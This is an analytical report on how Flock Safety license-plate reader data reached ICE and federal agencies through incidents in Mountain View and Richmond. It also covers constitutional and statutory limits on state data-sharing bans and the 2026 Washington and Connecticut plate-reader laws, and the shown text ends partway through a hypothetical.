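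SB 34 forbids the federal access but allows sharing among California agencies, so most of the 600,000 searches probably broke only the city's own policy. Any that officers ran for ICE or another outside agency would be exceptions. Police chief Mike Canfield said nothing "jumped off the page" in an initial review. The newspaper could not check because the police had blacked out the search reasons in the records they released.

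The city called the episode "a system failure on Flock Safety's part." Canfield said Flock never told the police that nationwide search was on, or that it had later been turned off. Flock's spokesperson, Paris Lewbel, did not dispute this in an emailed reply, saying only that the company would address the concerns directly with the chief.

Reports from elsewhere in California make Mountain View's account more believable. A Flock error reopened Ventura County's data in 2025. The drivers say in their lawsuit that police in Los Altos also found the feature turned on without their approval. Los Gatan quoted Santa Cruz police chief Bernie Escalante as saying the national search tool had been "activated in a way that improperly allowed" out-of-state searches. Mountain View also says Flock assured the city that it "no longer" enables access from outside California, which suggests that such access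 was once possible.

But the police should have noticed sooner. Flock says every agency can see its sharing settings at all times, and statewide search was on for nearly 17 months. The department's regular audits mostly checked its own officers' searches. The department looked more deeply only after the newspaper requested records in July 2025.

Mountain View police also chose to do some of the risky sharing. They had approved access for El Cajon, which ran about 7,000 searches of Mountain View's data between December 2024 and December 2025. Mountain View revoked El Cajon's access on January 30, 2026, almost four months after the Attorney General sued El Cajon, and only after the newspaper asked about it.

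A record of who changed the two settings would resolve much of the dispute, but neither side appears to have published one. On the available evidence, Flock probably caused the problem and the police let it continue. Canfield switched off all 30 cameras on February 2, pending a city council decision, according to Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026).

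### Richmond: a federal analyst inside a local account

On February 7, 2025, an analyst from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asked the police department in Richmond, Virginia, for access to its license-plate readers to help with investigations in and around the city, and the department's Flock administrator agreed. The analyst kept that access after ATF's mission expanded in March to include immigration enforcement, according to the City of Richmond's *ATF Access to RPD License Plate Readers Terminated* (2025).

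The analyst looked up 49 plates and got more than 400 results. The city says 35 of the plates related to ATF's usual work, such as gun crime, and 14 to immigration enforcement cases of the kind HSI pursues. Over a quarter of the results concerned four people who had escaped from an ICE detention center in Farmville, Virginia. These figures are unusually informative because they include what the searches found.

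On June 11, 2025, Flock alerted the department's new administrator that two of the analyst's searches, with "ICE" in the query field, had "inadvertently accessed Illinois vehicle data." In its statement, the city called this a violation of Illinois law. The administrator ended the analyst's access within five minutes of discovering it, and an audit found no other outside users.

The dates suggest that Flock's filter for Illinois did not exist yet when the incident occurred. Flock sent the alert a day before it says it launched the filter. In a request to Richmond police, a reporter also dated a set of searches marked "ICE" to between about March 31 and April 9. The Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Miller, makes it look as if the filter failed, because it sets the incident beside Flock's statement that it automatically blocks such searches in Illinois. The filter could have failed only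 if Mount Prospect was right that Flock already had one that spring.

Accounts of the Illinois searches also differ. The Post says the federal user was looking for an immigrant in Illinois. ATF told the city that all its searches were for investigations in Virginia. It said the analyst had left the state off a plate number, which produced a match from another state. ATF's explanation is consistent with Flock's use of the word "inadvertently," but nobody outside the agencies seems to have checked it.

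ATF also said that all the searches involved criminal activity, not civil immigration enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with the city's figure of 14 plates. ATF said those 14 cases involved people with a crime or criminal background, but that does not make deporting them a criminal matter. ATF added that no arrest resulted "solely" from the data, so the data may still have contributed to arrests.

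Flock's current filter would catch the word "ICE," and Virginia is now one of the states it covers. The federal label might not have helped, because the analyst was using Richmond's system and the reporter's request described the searches as Richmond's own. The department only learned that a federal analyst had been using its system for four months because two searches reached data from a state with a stricter law.

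Richmond police chief Rick Edwards said that no federal agency would have access in the future. Richmond later also stopped sharing data with Virginia agencies that have 287(g) agreements with ICE, the city announced. In February 2026, Edwards reassured residents that state law bars anyone outside Virginia law enforcement from using the cameras, according to Axios' *Richmond police defend Flock cameras as backlash grows* (2026).

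A Richmond sergeant broke that rule early in 2026 after an FBI agent investigating a homicide asked for an image of a vehicle, according to the City of Richmond's *Routine ALPR Audit Identifies Single Policy Violation* (2026). The department caught the violation in a monthly audit. WTVR (2026) reported that Edwards said sharing data "even of a single vehicle" with federal partners is prohibited, and that the local prosecutor declined to bring charges. The case did not involve immigration, but an ICE agent could ask for an image in the same way. Blocking federal accounts did not prevent the violation because the sergeant was an authorized user.

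### Who is responsible for the settings

Flock says that customers own the data, decide who can access it and choose whom to share it with, and that the company does not determine or authorize individual searches. This argument has some force, because communities disagree about immigration enforcement and a private company in Atlanta is a poor choice to decide for them. Richmond's trouble began when a police administrator approved a federal user, the kind of decision Flock leaves to customers.

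Critics respond that Flock designs the options police choose from. The ACLU, writing about how long police keep data, holds the company responsible for "building the door and handing out the keys." The same reasoning applies to sharing, since Flock wrote the rules of National Lookup and gave Border Patrol access to it.

Owning the data may also give customers less control than it suggests. Lawyers who reviewed Flock's contracts say the contracts do not clearly define who owns the data (Gioino (2026), *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*). The police oversight board in Berkeley, California, found that if another company bought Flock, the contract would let Flock transfer the city's agreement and data to the buyer without the city's consent. Flock could also keep anonymized data derived from the city's records forever (Berkeley PAB (2026)). Langley concedes that some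 contract language "has confused the public" but insists that customers have always owned the data.

Customers need to understand data sharing to control it, and Flock has not always helped them do so. In March 2026, a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary in Virginia how they shared their Flock data. The police chief, Don Butler, asked Flock. *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026) reports that a Flock vice president replied with scripted answers to other questions, including whether anyone had hacked Flock, and suggested that Butler forward them to residents. The college called the exchange standard.

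Flock has accepted part of the criticism. It told California police that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have better supported their compliance, and Langley had made a similar concession about the federal pilots. Although neither statement accepts legal liability, they weaken the argument that customers were solely responsible for the sharing.

A California court may have to decide whether unauthorized access continued after Flock removed the state from National Lookup. Two drivers sued Flock in February 2026, arguing that it had, as Courthouse News' *California drivers accuse Flock Safety of sharing data* reported. The *Javorsky vs Flock complaint* (2026) overstates the law when it says SB 34 bars Flock and other operators from sharing data with federal or out-of-state police, because the sharing rule applies only to public agencies.

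Daniel Javorsky and four other drivers filed the newer lawsuit in Alameda County on November 25, 2026. It makes three claims under other parts of SB 34, about Flock's security, privacy policy and search records. The security claim is probably the most important for data sharing. *Flock Safety License Plate Reader Cameras Lawsuit*, a page from the drivers' law firm, Gibbs Mura, quotes the law as requiring operators to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices" to protect plate data from unauthorized access. The drivers also claim negligence and invasion of privacy. They want damages and an order to stop Flock from sharing California data with federal and out-of-state agencies.

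To win on the security claim, the drivers must show that Flock is an operator under SB 34, which Flock denies. Mountain View helps them because a company that turns on a setting without its customer's knowledge looks much like an operator. Richmond would help them less, even if it were in California, because the customer there opened the account. The drivers must also show that Flock knowingly caused them harm. An engineer's mistake that nobody noticed might not meet that test. Flock would have more trouble explaining why it left nationwide search available in California for well over a year after the Attorney General's bulletin.

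## How far a state can keep plate data from federal agencies

A state can forbid its police to give plate data to ICE, and federal courts have sided with states and cities in nearly every recent case about such refusals. But a state has little power to stop ICE from getting the data with a warrant, buying similar data, using federal cameras or asking police in a more willing state.

### The rule against commandeering

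Under the Tenth Amendment, states keep the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. The Supreme Court has held that the federal government can't order states to carry out its programs, a practice lawyers call commandeering. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a requirement that local sheriffs and police chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting, ruling that Congress also can't forbid states to pass a law. The Court also held in *Murphy* that a federal law overrides state law only if it regulates private people or companies.

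A federal appeals court applied these cases to immigration in *United States v. California* (2019). The first Trump administration had sued over SB 54, which bars California police from spending staff time on immigration enforcement. The court accepted that the law might make deportations harder, but held that California was free to refuse its help. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

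Judge Lindsay Jenkins took the same view in July 2025 and dismissed the second Trump administration's lawsuit against Illinois, Chicago and Cook County. Jenkins found that cooperation under federal immigration law is "permissive, not mandatory," as quoted in Reason magazine (2025). The policies amounted to a refusal to help federal agents but did not thwart them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

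A panel of judges in Chicago heard the administration's appeal on October 29, 2026. Justice Department attorney Michael Talent told them that because local authorities won't share information, agents have to wait outside detention facilities and make dangerous arrests on the street. Judge Rebecca Taibleson replied that Congress had been "a little bit cute or cagey" about what states must do, but had "clearly stopped short of requiring" them to share information or hand people over. WTTW News' *Judges Weigh Trump Appeal After Lawsuit Seeking to Overturn, Illinois, Chicago Sanctuary* (2026) reports that the panel did not rule that day.

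Other courts have mostly agreed with Jenkins. In June 2026 a judge dismissed a similar lawsuit against Los Angeles (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. court dismisses Trump administration lawsuit over Los Angeles sanctuary city policy*). Law360's *Minn. Judge Tosses DOJ Sanctuary Policies Suit* reports the same result in Minnesota. Boston and New York City also won (Grawert, 2026, *Court Says Local Police Can’t Be Forced to Spend Resources on Federal*; Somin, 2026, *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case*). The administration won a rare victory in late summer, but it depended on an unusual link to the Constitution's protection of contracts (Somin, 2026, *Trump Loses Two More Sanctuary City Cases*).

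None of these cases appears to have concerned plate readers, but a New Jersey ruling comes fairly close. A federal court upheld the governor's order barring immigration officers from nonpublic areas of state property, with a few exceptions, such as when they have a federal court order. Somin, a law professor, calls the reasoning straightforward, because New Jersey can't be forced to let federal officers use its property. If a state can keep ICE out of its offices, it should also be able to keep ICE out of its police database, though the comparison is weaker when the data is stored on Flock's servers.

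The form of the state rule could also matter. The administration argued that Illinois discriminates against federal immigration officials. Jenkins rejected this partly because only the federal government enforces civil immigration law, so there was nobody to compare those officials with, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois*. A ban based on who receives the data, like California's, is even harder to attack as discriminatory because, as the state reads it, it treats ICE no worse than the police in Nevada. A ban based on how the data will be used is more open to that attack if it mentions only immigration.

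The Court in *Printz* did not decide whether Congress can require states merely to report information, which takes much less work than a background check. Jenkins concluded that a federal duty to share information would violate the rule against commandeering. A higher court could disagree, but Congress would first have to create such a duty, and so far it has not.

### Section 1373 and a car's location

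The federal statute that comes closest to barring state limits on sharing plate data is 8 U.S.C. 1373. It forbids governments to restrict the exchange with immigration authorities of "information regarding the citizenship or immigration status, lawful or unlawful, of any individual," but it does not require anyone to share that information.

A plate-reader record does not show whether the driver is a citizen. ICE learns nothing new about anyone's status even from an alert based on its own hotlist. Jenkins held that section 1373 covers only a person's legal classification under federal law. The appeals court in the California case had read the section the same way and ruled that California could restrict the sharing of release dates and addresses. A home address is at least as useful to ICE as a sighting of a car, so if the address is not immigration status, it is hard to see why the sighting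 would be.

The federal government reads "regarding" in section 1373 much more broadly. In its complaint against New York, the Justice Department argues that the state's Green Light Law, which deals with motor-vehicle records, does "exactly" what the section forbids. On that reading, a car's location might also be covered, because ICE would use it to find someone whose status is in question. But the same reasoning could cover a school timetable or an electricity bill, and Congress would have had little need to mention status if it meant anything that helps locate a person.

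If section 1373 is valid, Washington State can't punish a deputy for telling ICE that a driver is in the country without permission, but it can still forbid the deputy from looking up where the driver parked last night and passing that on to ICE.

The closest test of a ban on sharing vehicle data is the federal government's lawsuit over New York's Green Light Law, which lets undocumented immigrants get driver's licenses and bars the motor-vehicle department from sharing certain records with immigration agencies. Judge Anne Nardacci dismissed the suit in December 2025, and the government appealed in February 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of New York*. Nardacci wrote that the disputed provisions "do not directly regulate the federal government" but control what state officials release, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New York's 'Green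 Light Law' Survives Constitutional Challenge* (2025).

New York's DMV records contain more information about immigration than plate data does. The state's law lets officials share immigration status but restricts information such as place of birth and country of origin, according to the Immigrant Legal Resource Center's summary, *Suit Against State of New York Sanctuary DMV Policy*. If the law survives the appeal, bans on sharing plate data should be fairly safe from section 1373. Those bans could also survive if New York loses because birthplace is too closely tied to status. The outcome is less predictable than the run of state victories suggests, because the same appeals court upheld section 1373 in 1999, long before *Murphy*.

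Jenkins also gave states a second defense by ruling that section 1373 can't override state law at all, because it gives orders to governments and does not regulate private actors. But a federal statute that gave Flock the right to share data with ICE would regulate a private business, so it could probably override a state law that prohibited the sharing.

### Warrants, subpoenas and the Senate hearing

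A likely supporter of these laws has publicly questioned their value. At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on plate readers on September 23, 2026, Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois asked Chad Marlow, a policy counsel at the ACLU, whether other states had laws like the one in Illinois. Marlow answered that "the value of those laws is limited," according to *Congress probes Flock; Illinois immigration surveillance law may be moot* (Reed, 2026).

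Marlow said that if ICE arrived with a judicial warrant or an administrative subpoena, "it would not matter much what Illinois law said about it." Federal agents could also bypass the law, Marlow said, if one officer with access to the data ran a search for them.

Marlow is right about judicial warrants, because a state can't tell its police to ignore a federal judge's order. Jenkins suggested that ICE get a criminal warrant if it wants to force cooperation. But a judge issues a search warrant only on probable cause, usually that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Overstaying a visa is generally a civil violation, so in many deportation cases ICE would have no crime to cite in the application. The administrative warrants that ICE signs itself let agents arrest a person but don't require a police department to search its records.

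An administrative subpoena is weaker than Marlow's answer implies. Immigration officers can issue one without a judge but can't enforce it themselves. If a police department refuses, the government has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the department can object there. Courts usually enforce a subpoena if the agency has the authority to issue it and the records are relevant, so the department would often lose.

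The rule against commandeering state governments might not protect a state ban from a federal subpoena. *Murphy v. NCAA* allows Congress to regulate an activity that both states and private parties engage in if the law applies to both, and federal agencies can subpoena banks and landlords as well as sheriffs. Courts have not settled how far that reasoning applies to demands for police records, and a state ban at least gives a police department grounds to make the federal government argue the point in court.

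ICE could also send the subpoena to Flock. The commandeering rule protects states, so Flock, a company in Georgia, can't invoke it. Whether the customer finds out in time to object depends on the contract and on state law. Virginia requires the vendor to notify the department unless the law prevents it, and Washington's 2026 law has a warrant rule for vendors.

A subpoena reaches only data that still exists, so short retention limits what ICE can get regardless of how a court rules on the sharing ban. If a department keeps plate data for seven days, ICE can get at most the previous week's records, plus any older ones saved as evidence. The department can't let data expire while it fights the subpoena, because it generally has to preserve whatever it held when the demand arrived.

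Even when ICE wins, a subpoena gives it much narrower access than Border Patrol had in 2025. The government has to name the records it wants, and the department knows about the request.

Marlow's point about the single officer describes a way to break the law. Better audits could reduce that weakness in enforcement, but they can't prevent disclosure under a valid warrant.

Neither *Flock cameras draw bipartisan concerns at Senate hearing* (Roll Call, 2026) nor *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026) reports a rebuttal to Marlow. Durbin called for a balance between privacy and security and said "Congress needs to lead the way." Flock was not there to respond because Langley had declined to testify, as had the heads of Axon, Motorola Solutions and Verkada. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Langley had sent a letter acknowledging that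 Flock does very little to oversee its customers' searches and relies on them to police themselves.

### Purchased data, federal cameras and other states' records

A federal agency that can't get plate data from police may be able to buy it. In May 2026 the FBI was preparing to spend $36 million on nationwide plate-reader data, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a research and advocacy group. The FBI is not an immigration agency, but it can pass data to one.

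State sharing rules mostly don't restrict federal purchases of plate data from private companies. California's rule applies only to public agencies, so a company that photographs plates with its own cameras can sell the data without breaking it. Illinois's rule covers private owners of plate readers in some circumstances, but it may not apply when the buyer is federal.

A state law forbidding companies to sell plate data to ICE would be harder to defend than one restricting the state's own police. The commandeering rule does not protect state laws that regulate private businesses, and the Constitution forbids states to discriminate against the federal government or those who deal with it. In the California litigation, the trial judge blocked a state law that punished private employers for voluntarily letting immigration agents into nonpublic areas of a workplace. A ban on selling plate data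 to anyone, or to any government, would be easier to defend because it would not single out ICE.

Federal agencies also have their own plate readers. The Congressional Research Service notes that CBP uses them at ports of entry and that bills in Congress would require the agency to report on their use at checkpoints. A state can't set retention limits or restrict the permitted purposes for cameras that the federal government owns and runs. By the logic of the New Jersey ruling, it could probably refuse to let federal agencies mount them on state property. That would inconvenience the agencies, but a camera on federal or private land can record the same road.

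The route through police in other states is the hardest for a state to close. When a car from Chicago crosses into Indiana, Indiana's cameras record its plate, and Illinois has no say over what Indiana's police do with the record. Under the commandeering rule, a state is as free to help ICE as it is to refuse. Even with records from its own cameras, Illinois can only end access for out-of-state police who break their written declaration, and it would struggle to punish them or get the data back.

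Some of a state's own data may also sit in a national system. In 2024, the Illinois State Police had hundreds of plate readers along expressways, which made more than 141 million detections in a single month. The software uploads the photographs to the Law Enforcement Archival Reporting Network, a database of plate data from around the country. The state law that created the program allows searches only for serious crimes such as carjacking, and for highway conditions and safety. Once the photographs are uploaded, that limit depends partly on how access to them is set up, although uploading does not by itself let outsiders search them.

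### Why the Fourth Amendment has not supplied the limit

State sharing bans would matter much less if the Constitution required a warrant for every lookup of plate data. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history. Drivers have argued that a network of plate readers reveals much the same information about their movements.

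The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected that argument on December 7, 2026, in a lawsuit by two Cook County drivers against the Illinois State Police. Chief Judge Michael Brennan (2026), in *Scholl v. Illinois State Police*, concluded that the state's use of the expressway cameras, as the drivers described it, is not an unconstitutional search. He reasoned that the cameras photograph plates that drivers must display in public and do not reveal "the whole of anyone's physical movements" (quoted in Miller, 2026, *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*). Unlike a phone, an expressway camera does not record where a driver goes after leaving the expressway. The US Justice Department supported Illinois in this case while suing it over its immigration policies.

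The ruling is narrow. The trial court had allowed the drivers to challenge only the collection of plate data and not its retrieval, and the appeals court did not decide whether retrieving stored data is a search. It also left open whether the answer would change with:

- a denser network of cameras
- cameras on residential streets
- longer retention
- access to a nationwide pool of other agencies' data

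Much of this list describes Flock's network, so the decision gives Flock less comfort than the result suggests.

Other courts have split. In January 2026, a federal court in Virginia held that Norfolk's citywide system is not a search, a decision that Parsi (2026) criticizes in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, written for the advocacy group Secure Justice. The October ruling in Oklahoma reached the opposite conclusion. In November, Tokson (2026) argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional, but that claim now looks too strong after the Seventh Circuit's decision a month later.

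Even a clear court win for drivers might do little for someone facing deportation. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that immigration judges can generally consider illegally obtained evidence, although it left room for exceptions in extreme cases. By the time a judge considers the evidence, ICE has also usually found the person, which is why it wanted the plate data.

### Bills in Congress

In *Why I Am Investigating Flock*, Hawley wrote that the only privacy protections for most Americans are, in practice, "those found in one company's internal policies." He overlooks the states that have plate-reader laws, but he describes federal law fairly. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap in federal law.

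| Proposal | What it would do | Likely effect on a stricter state law |
|---|---|---|
| Rep. Tim Burchett's bill, apparently H.R. 9800 | Bar federal agencies from buying, running or accessing plate readers, and bar state and local governments from spending federal money on them | Leaves it in place and closes most federal routes around it |
| H.R. 9716 | Require a federal judge's warrant before federal law enforcement can access data from state and local systems | Leaves it in place; a state could still refuse voluntary sharing |
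| Rep. Keith Self's proposal | Require a warrant for federal use of state or local Flock data, except in emergencies, and restrict federal funds | Same as H.R. 9716 |
| H.R. 8470 | Require a warrant for searches of certain data held by third parties, with no exception for plate data | Probably leaves it in place |
| Rep. Thomas Massie's bill | Bar federal funds for the cameras or their data, except for tolls and border security | Leaves it in place |
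| Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi's bill | Tie some transportation funds to a state ban on plate readers, except for tolls, stolen vehicles and missing people | Pushes states to go further than nearly all of them have |

The last column is an inference from summaries by Roll Call and the Congressional Research Service, neither of which mentions a clause overriding state law. Most of the bills restrict federal agencies or federal money, and a state can add its own limits without contradicting those restrictions. The Washington Times (2026) reported that, as of August, no bill would have banned the cameras outright.

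H.R. 9800 would restrict immigration enforcement the most. Federal agencies would have to delete data they obtained in violation of the ban, and nobody could use it in a court or "administrative proceeding." Deportation hearings are administrative proceedings, so the bill would exclude the data from them, which the Fourth Amendment mostly does not do.

A warrant requirement would also have a large effect, because ICE would have trouble getting warrants in purely civil cases. Much would depend on how a court interpreted "access," since an ICE agent can get results from a sheriff's deputy without using the system. Massie's exception for border security could be just as important, since CBP would presumably claim that many of its searches qualify.

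At the September hearing, Alasdair Whitney of the Institute for Justice suggested that Congress could attach conditions to federal police funding so that states adopt limits like those in the group's model law. The model law requires a warrant for historical location data in most cases and restricts sharing. "The warrant requirement is the bare minimum," Whitney told the senators. An amendment to a highway bill earlier in the year would have gone much further by barring recipients of federal highway money from using plate readers, except for tolls. EPIC and more than 40 other groups supported the amendment.

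The federal government could also use funding conditions to weaken the state bans. Courts have stopped the Trump administration from withholding money from uncooperative states and cities, often because Congress had not authorized the conditions, Somin explains. Congress could authorize them, for example by offering police grants only to states that share plate data with ICE, though there are limits on how much it can pressure states. None of the bills in the table would do that. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced.

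## The laws passed in 2026: Washington, Connecticut and others

At least six states passed plate-reader laws in 2026, and five of them limit the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. Washington has the tightest limit on sharing with outside police and makes deliberate misuse a crime. Connecticut puts more pressure on companies such as Flock and less on individual officers. Kentucky's law does not mention immigration.

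### What Washington police may use plate readers for

Washington's Senate Bill 6002, known as the Driver Privacy Act, took effect as soon as Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on March 30. The Senate had passed it 39 to 10 and the House 84 to 10, according to the enacted text, the Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026). Like Virginia's 2025 law, it lists what police may do with plate readers and forbids the rest. An officer may look up a vehicle only if it is:

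- stolen
- associated with a missing or endangered person
- registered to someone with an outstanding warrant for a felony or gross misdemeanor
- related to a felony or gross misdemeanor

A gross misdemeanor is the more serious kind of misdemeanor, such as drunk driving. Overstaying a visa is neither a gross misdemeanor nor a felony, so the list alone rules out lookups for most deportation cases. The law also expressly forbids using plate readers for "immigration investigation or enforcement."

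That ban applies "in accordance with" a section of the Keep Washington Working Act that lets local police help with criminal cases. Because re-entering the country after deportation can be a federal felony, a department could argue that it may still look up a plate for a re-entry prosecution. The argument is not strong, since such a prosecution is plainly a form of immigration enforcement, but lawmakers could have ruled it out by adding the words "civil or criminal."

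The law also limits hotlists, allowing police to compare plates only with the databases it names, such as the FBI's list of kidnapped and missing people. The National Crime Information Center, whose files include ICE's "Immigration Violator" list, is not among them. But the law does name the state's criminal justice information system, so a department might argue that it can use any federal records available through that system. The department would still have to explain how acting on an ICE entry differs from immigration enforcement.

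Agencies may not collect plate data at or immediately around schools, courts, places of worship, food banks, or facilities that handle immigration matters or protected health care. The law gives no distance for "immediate surroundings," so a police department can't tell from the text whether it may use a camera across the street from a church.

Police must delete plate data after 21 days, with exceptions for evidence and court orders.

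### Washington's rules on sharing and search records

A Washington agency may not "disclose, share, or permit access to" plate data except as a judicial proceeding requires. It may give direct access to its system only to other state or local agencies that the law authorizes to collect plate data. Taken literally, the first clause would stop Seattle's police from sharing plate data with Tacoma's, which the second clause seems to allow. Courts will presumably treat the second as an exception to the first.

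El Cajon's argument that "any city" includes a city in Texas would be hard to make in Washington, where any agency that uses a plate reader must register it with the state's Attorney General. The Houston police probably could not do that.

Several clauses respond to the kind of access Border Patrol had in 2025. Vendors must provide technical controls that keep out unauthorized agencies, including federal civil immigration enforcement, and must turn off sharing with them by default. They may not change a system, for instance through an update that alters sharing permissions, "without the knowledge or explicit consent" of the agency using it. Mountain View's police would have had a good case under this clause. The word "or" weakens it, though, because a vendor could argue that an email announcing the change was enough, even if the police didn't agree to it.

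Police also need a probable-cause warrant to obtain privately held plate data. This rule binds Washington's own agencies, so it does not stop ICE from buying data from a company.

Washington's law requires each agency to record every search of its system and keep the record for two years. Each record must include the searcher's username and organization, the plate or other details used, the specific purpose, any offense type and case number, and the location of the cameras. In December 2025, Flock announced shorter logs that leave out officers' names and plates. Those logs would be hard to reconcile with the law, which requires records of "all access to the system" and requires agencies to obtain the vendor's records as well.

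But departments have to audit these records only once a year, while Virginia requires an audit at least every 30 days. By the time an annual audit finds a suspicious search, the police will usually have deleted the plate data needed to check what the searcher saw.

Outside researchers can probably still do the kind of study that exposed Border Patrol's access. Washington's law exempts plate data from public-records requests but not records of who searched it, according to *Closing the Blinds* (2026), a guide from MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments. Agencies must partly redact plates and other unique identifiers before releasing those records. These limits also address the fear that people could use public-records requests to stalk drivers, which had led some local leaders to cut back on cameras, as Goldstein-Street (2026) reported in the Washington State Standard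 article *Washington adds safeguards for Flock cameras*.

### Washington's penalties and critics

Anyone who willfully and intentionally searches or shares plate data in violation of the law commits a gross misdemeanor, punishable in Washington by up to 364 days in jail. A person injured by a violation can sue for damages and attorney's fees, and the section on lawsuits does not require proof that the violation was deliberate.

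A vendor's violation also counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer protection act, which the Attorney General enforces. The new law gives the Attorney General no specific power to fine a police department. But every department that wanted to keep using its plate readers had to register them with the Attorney General's office within 180 days, by September 26, 2026, and its head had to certify that the system met the law's requirements. The office therefore has a list of users and, for each one, a named official who is responsible if the certification is false.

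The ACLU of Washington had led the campaign for the bill but was disappointed with the result. The original version let police keep data for 72 hours and search it only for felonies. Lawmakers later extended the period to 21 days and added gross misdemeanors. Tee Sannon, the group's technology policy director, said the bill "does not provide meaningful protections for peoples' privacy." Its sponsor, Senator Yasmin Trudeau, called it "the strongest bill in the country" but also "the floor, not the ceiling."

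On immigration searches, Trudeau has the stronger argument, at least for the states covered here. The sharing rule can't stop ICE from getting data with a judicial warrant, and a 72-hour limit would have reduced how much it could get. Still, three days of sightings may be enough to work out where someone parks at night. Adding gross misdemeanors probably matters more, because it gives an officer who wants to help ICE more offenses to enter as a false reason for a search.

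### Connecticut's Public Act 26-14

Connecticut's plate-reader rules began as a separate bill, House Bill 5449, which lawmakers merged into a larger package on policing and government accountability, according to the ACLU of Connecticut's *S.B. 397* (2026). The group lists the result as a win. The governor signed the package on May 4, and the limits on using and sharing data took effect on October 1.

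A committee report of the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) records testimony that the original bill's seven-day limit on keeping data and its restrictions on federal access could hinder investigations and homeland security work. Paula Pearlman of the state's Freedom of Information Commission took no position on the bill but worried about making plate data confidential, because the public has an interest in overseeing how police use it. The final law allows agencies to keep data for up to 21 days. It keeps the plate data confidential but makes search logs and audits public once an agency has removed the plate data from them.

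Connecticut's immigration ban is broader than Washington's. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-14* (2026) bars public agencies from using plate data, or helping anyone else use it, to investigate a suspected immigration violation or assist "any civil or criminal immigration enforcement activity." The ban therefore covers re-entry prosecutions. The law lets police compare plates with the National Crime Information Center's database and does not exclude the "Immigration Violator" list, but the ban limits what they may do with the alerts.

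Who may receive the data depends on where they work:

| Recipient | Condition |
|---|---|
| Connecticut public agencies | A use the law allows |
| Police in New York, Massachusetts and Rhode Island | A written declaration that they will follow Connecticut's limits |
| Task forces that include a Connecticut agency | The same declaration, plus approval by the head of the task force (or a designee) for data relevant to a specific investigation |
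| All other police, including federal agencies | A judge's probable-cause warrant for the specific data, or a request about a possible match in the federal Terrorist Screening Database |

This is a compromise between the California and Illinois approaches. Nearby police, who are most likely to need the data for a stolen car, can get it by making a promise, while a sheriff in Texas needs a warrant. But a promise from New York is no easier to check than one made to an Illinois suburb. The terrorism exception also requires no warrant, and few people outside the government could check whether a driver was a possible match.

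Connecticut restricts standing access more than the other states do. An agency may not give a public agency "real-time, bulk or automatic access" except in response to a documented, case-specific request. This rule appears to apply even between neighboring Connecticut towns. If so, the usual Flock arrangement, in which one department opens its cameras to another indefinitely, would be hard to defend, though Flock could reply that each search with a case number meets the exception. Oddly, the law defines "public agency" as a Connecticut body, so this clause may not cover police in New York. A court might well find a way to avoid that result.

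### Connecticut's rules for vendors

Since May, Connecticut agencies have been able to sign or renew a plate-reader contract only if it bars the vendor from selling the data, sharing it without written authorization for a specific purpose, or allowing access that the vendor reasonably believes may serve immigration enforcement. The vendor may give outsiders access under a judge's warrant or court order, but a subpoena is not enough. If ICE sent Flock an administrative subpoena for a Connecticut town's data, Flock would break its contract by complying, though ICE could still ask a federal court for an order.

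The legislature soon removed one of the original act's strictest vendor rules, which would have barred a vendor from storing one agency's plate data together with another customer's. Section 46 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-76* (2026) deleted that rule but kept the requirement to follow recognized security practices. The 112-page act also covers school construction and tax credits. Flock pools its customers' readings on its own servers, so the rule could have forced it to rebuild its service for Connecticut. Separate storage would also have made an accidental nationwide search less likely, although sharing settings can connect separate databases too.

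The Attorney General can sue a vendor that breaks these rules and seek up to $2,500 per violation, plus damages for the people harmed. The act does not define what counts as one violation. If each unauthorized search did, an error like the one that opened Ventura County's data to about 364,000 searches could expose Flock to up to about $910 million. A court is unlikely to award that much, but the possibility gives the company a strong reason to check its settings.

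Police face milder consequences under the law. A person affected by a department's violation can ask a court to declare that the department broke the law and order it to stop, but can't get damages from it. If the vendor caused the violation, the vendor is liable instead of the agency, according to *Automated License Plate Reader System Data Privacy Requirements and Breach Notification Laws* (Chen, 2026), a summary from the legislature's research office. An officer who knowingly misuses plate data risks losing police certification only if the officer acted "with malicious intent." That wording fits an officer who stalks a former partner much better than one who looks up a plate because a friend at ICE asked for help.

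### An out-of-state officer asks for a plate on behalf of ICE

Suppose ICE wants to find a driver who has overstayed a visa. A sheriff's deputy in Texas emails police in Spokane, Washington, and Hartford, Connecticut, to ask where the driver's car has been. The deputy mentions ICE but has no warrant.

In Spokane, section 5 of the Washington law bars the officer from answering the deputy because no judicial proceeding requires the disclosure. The officer would have to refuse whatever the deputy's purpose, even if the deputy claimed that the car was stolen. Section 3 separately forbids the officer to run the search for ICE. If the deputy tried to search Spokane's cameras directly, section 5 should already have prevented that access, and Flock would share the blame if its settings had allowed it.

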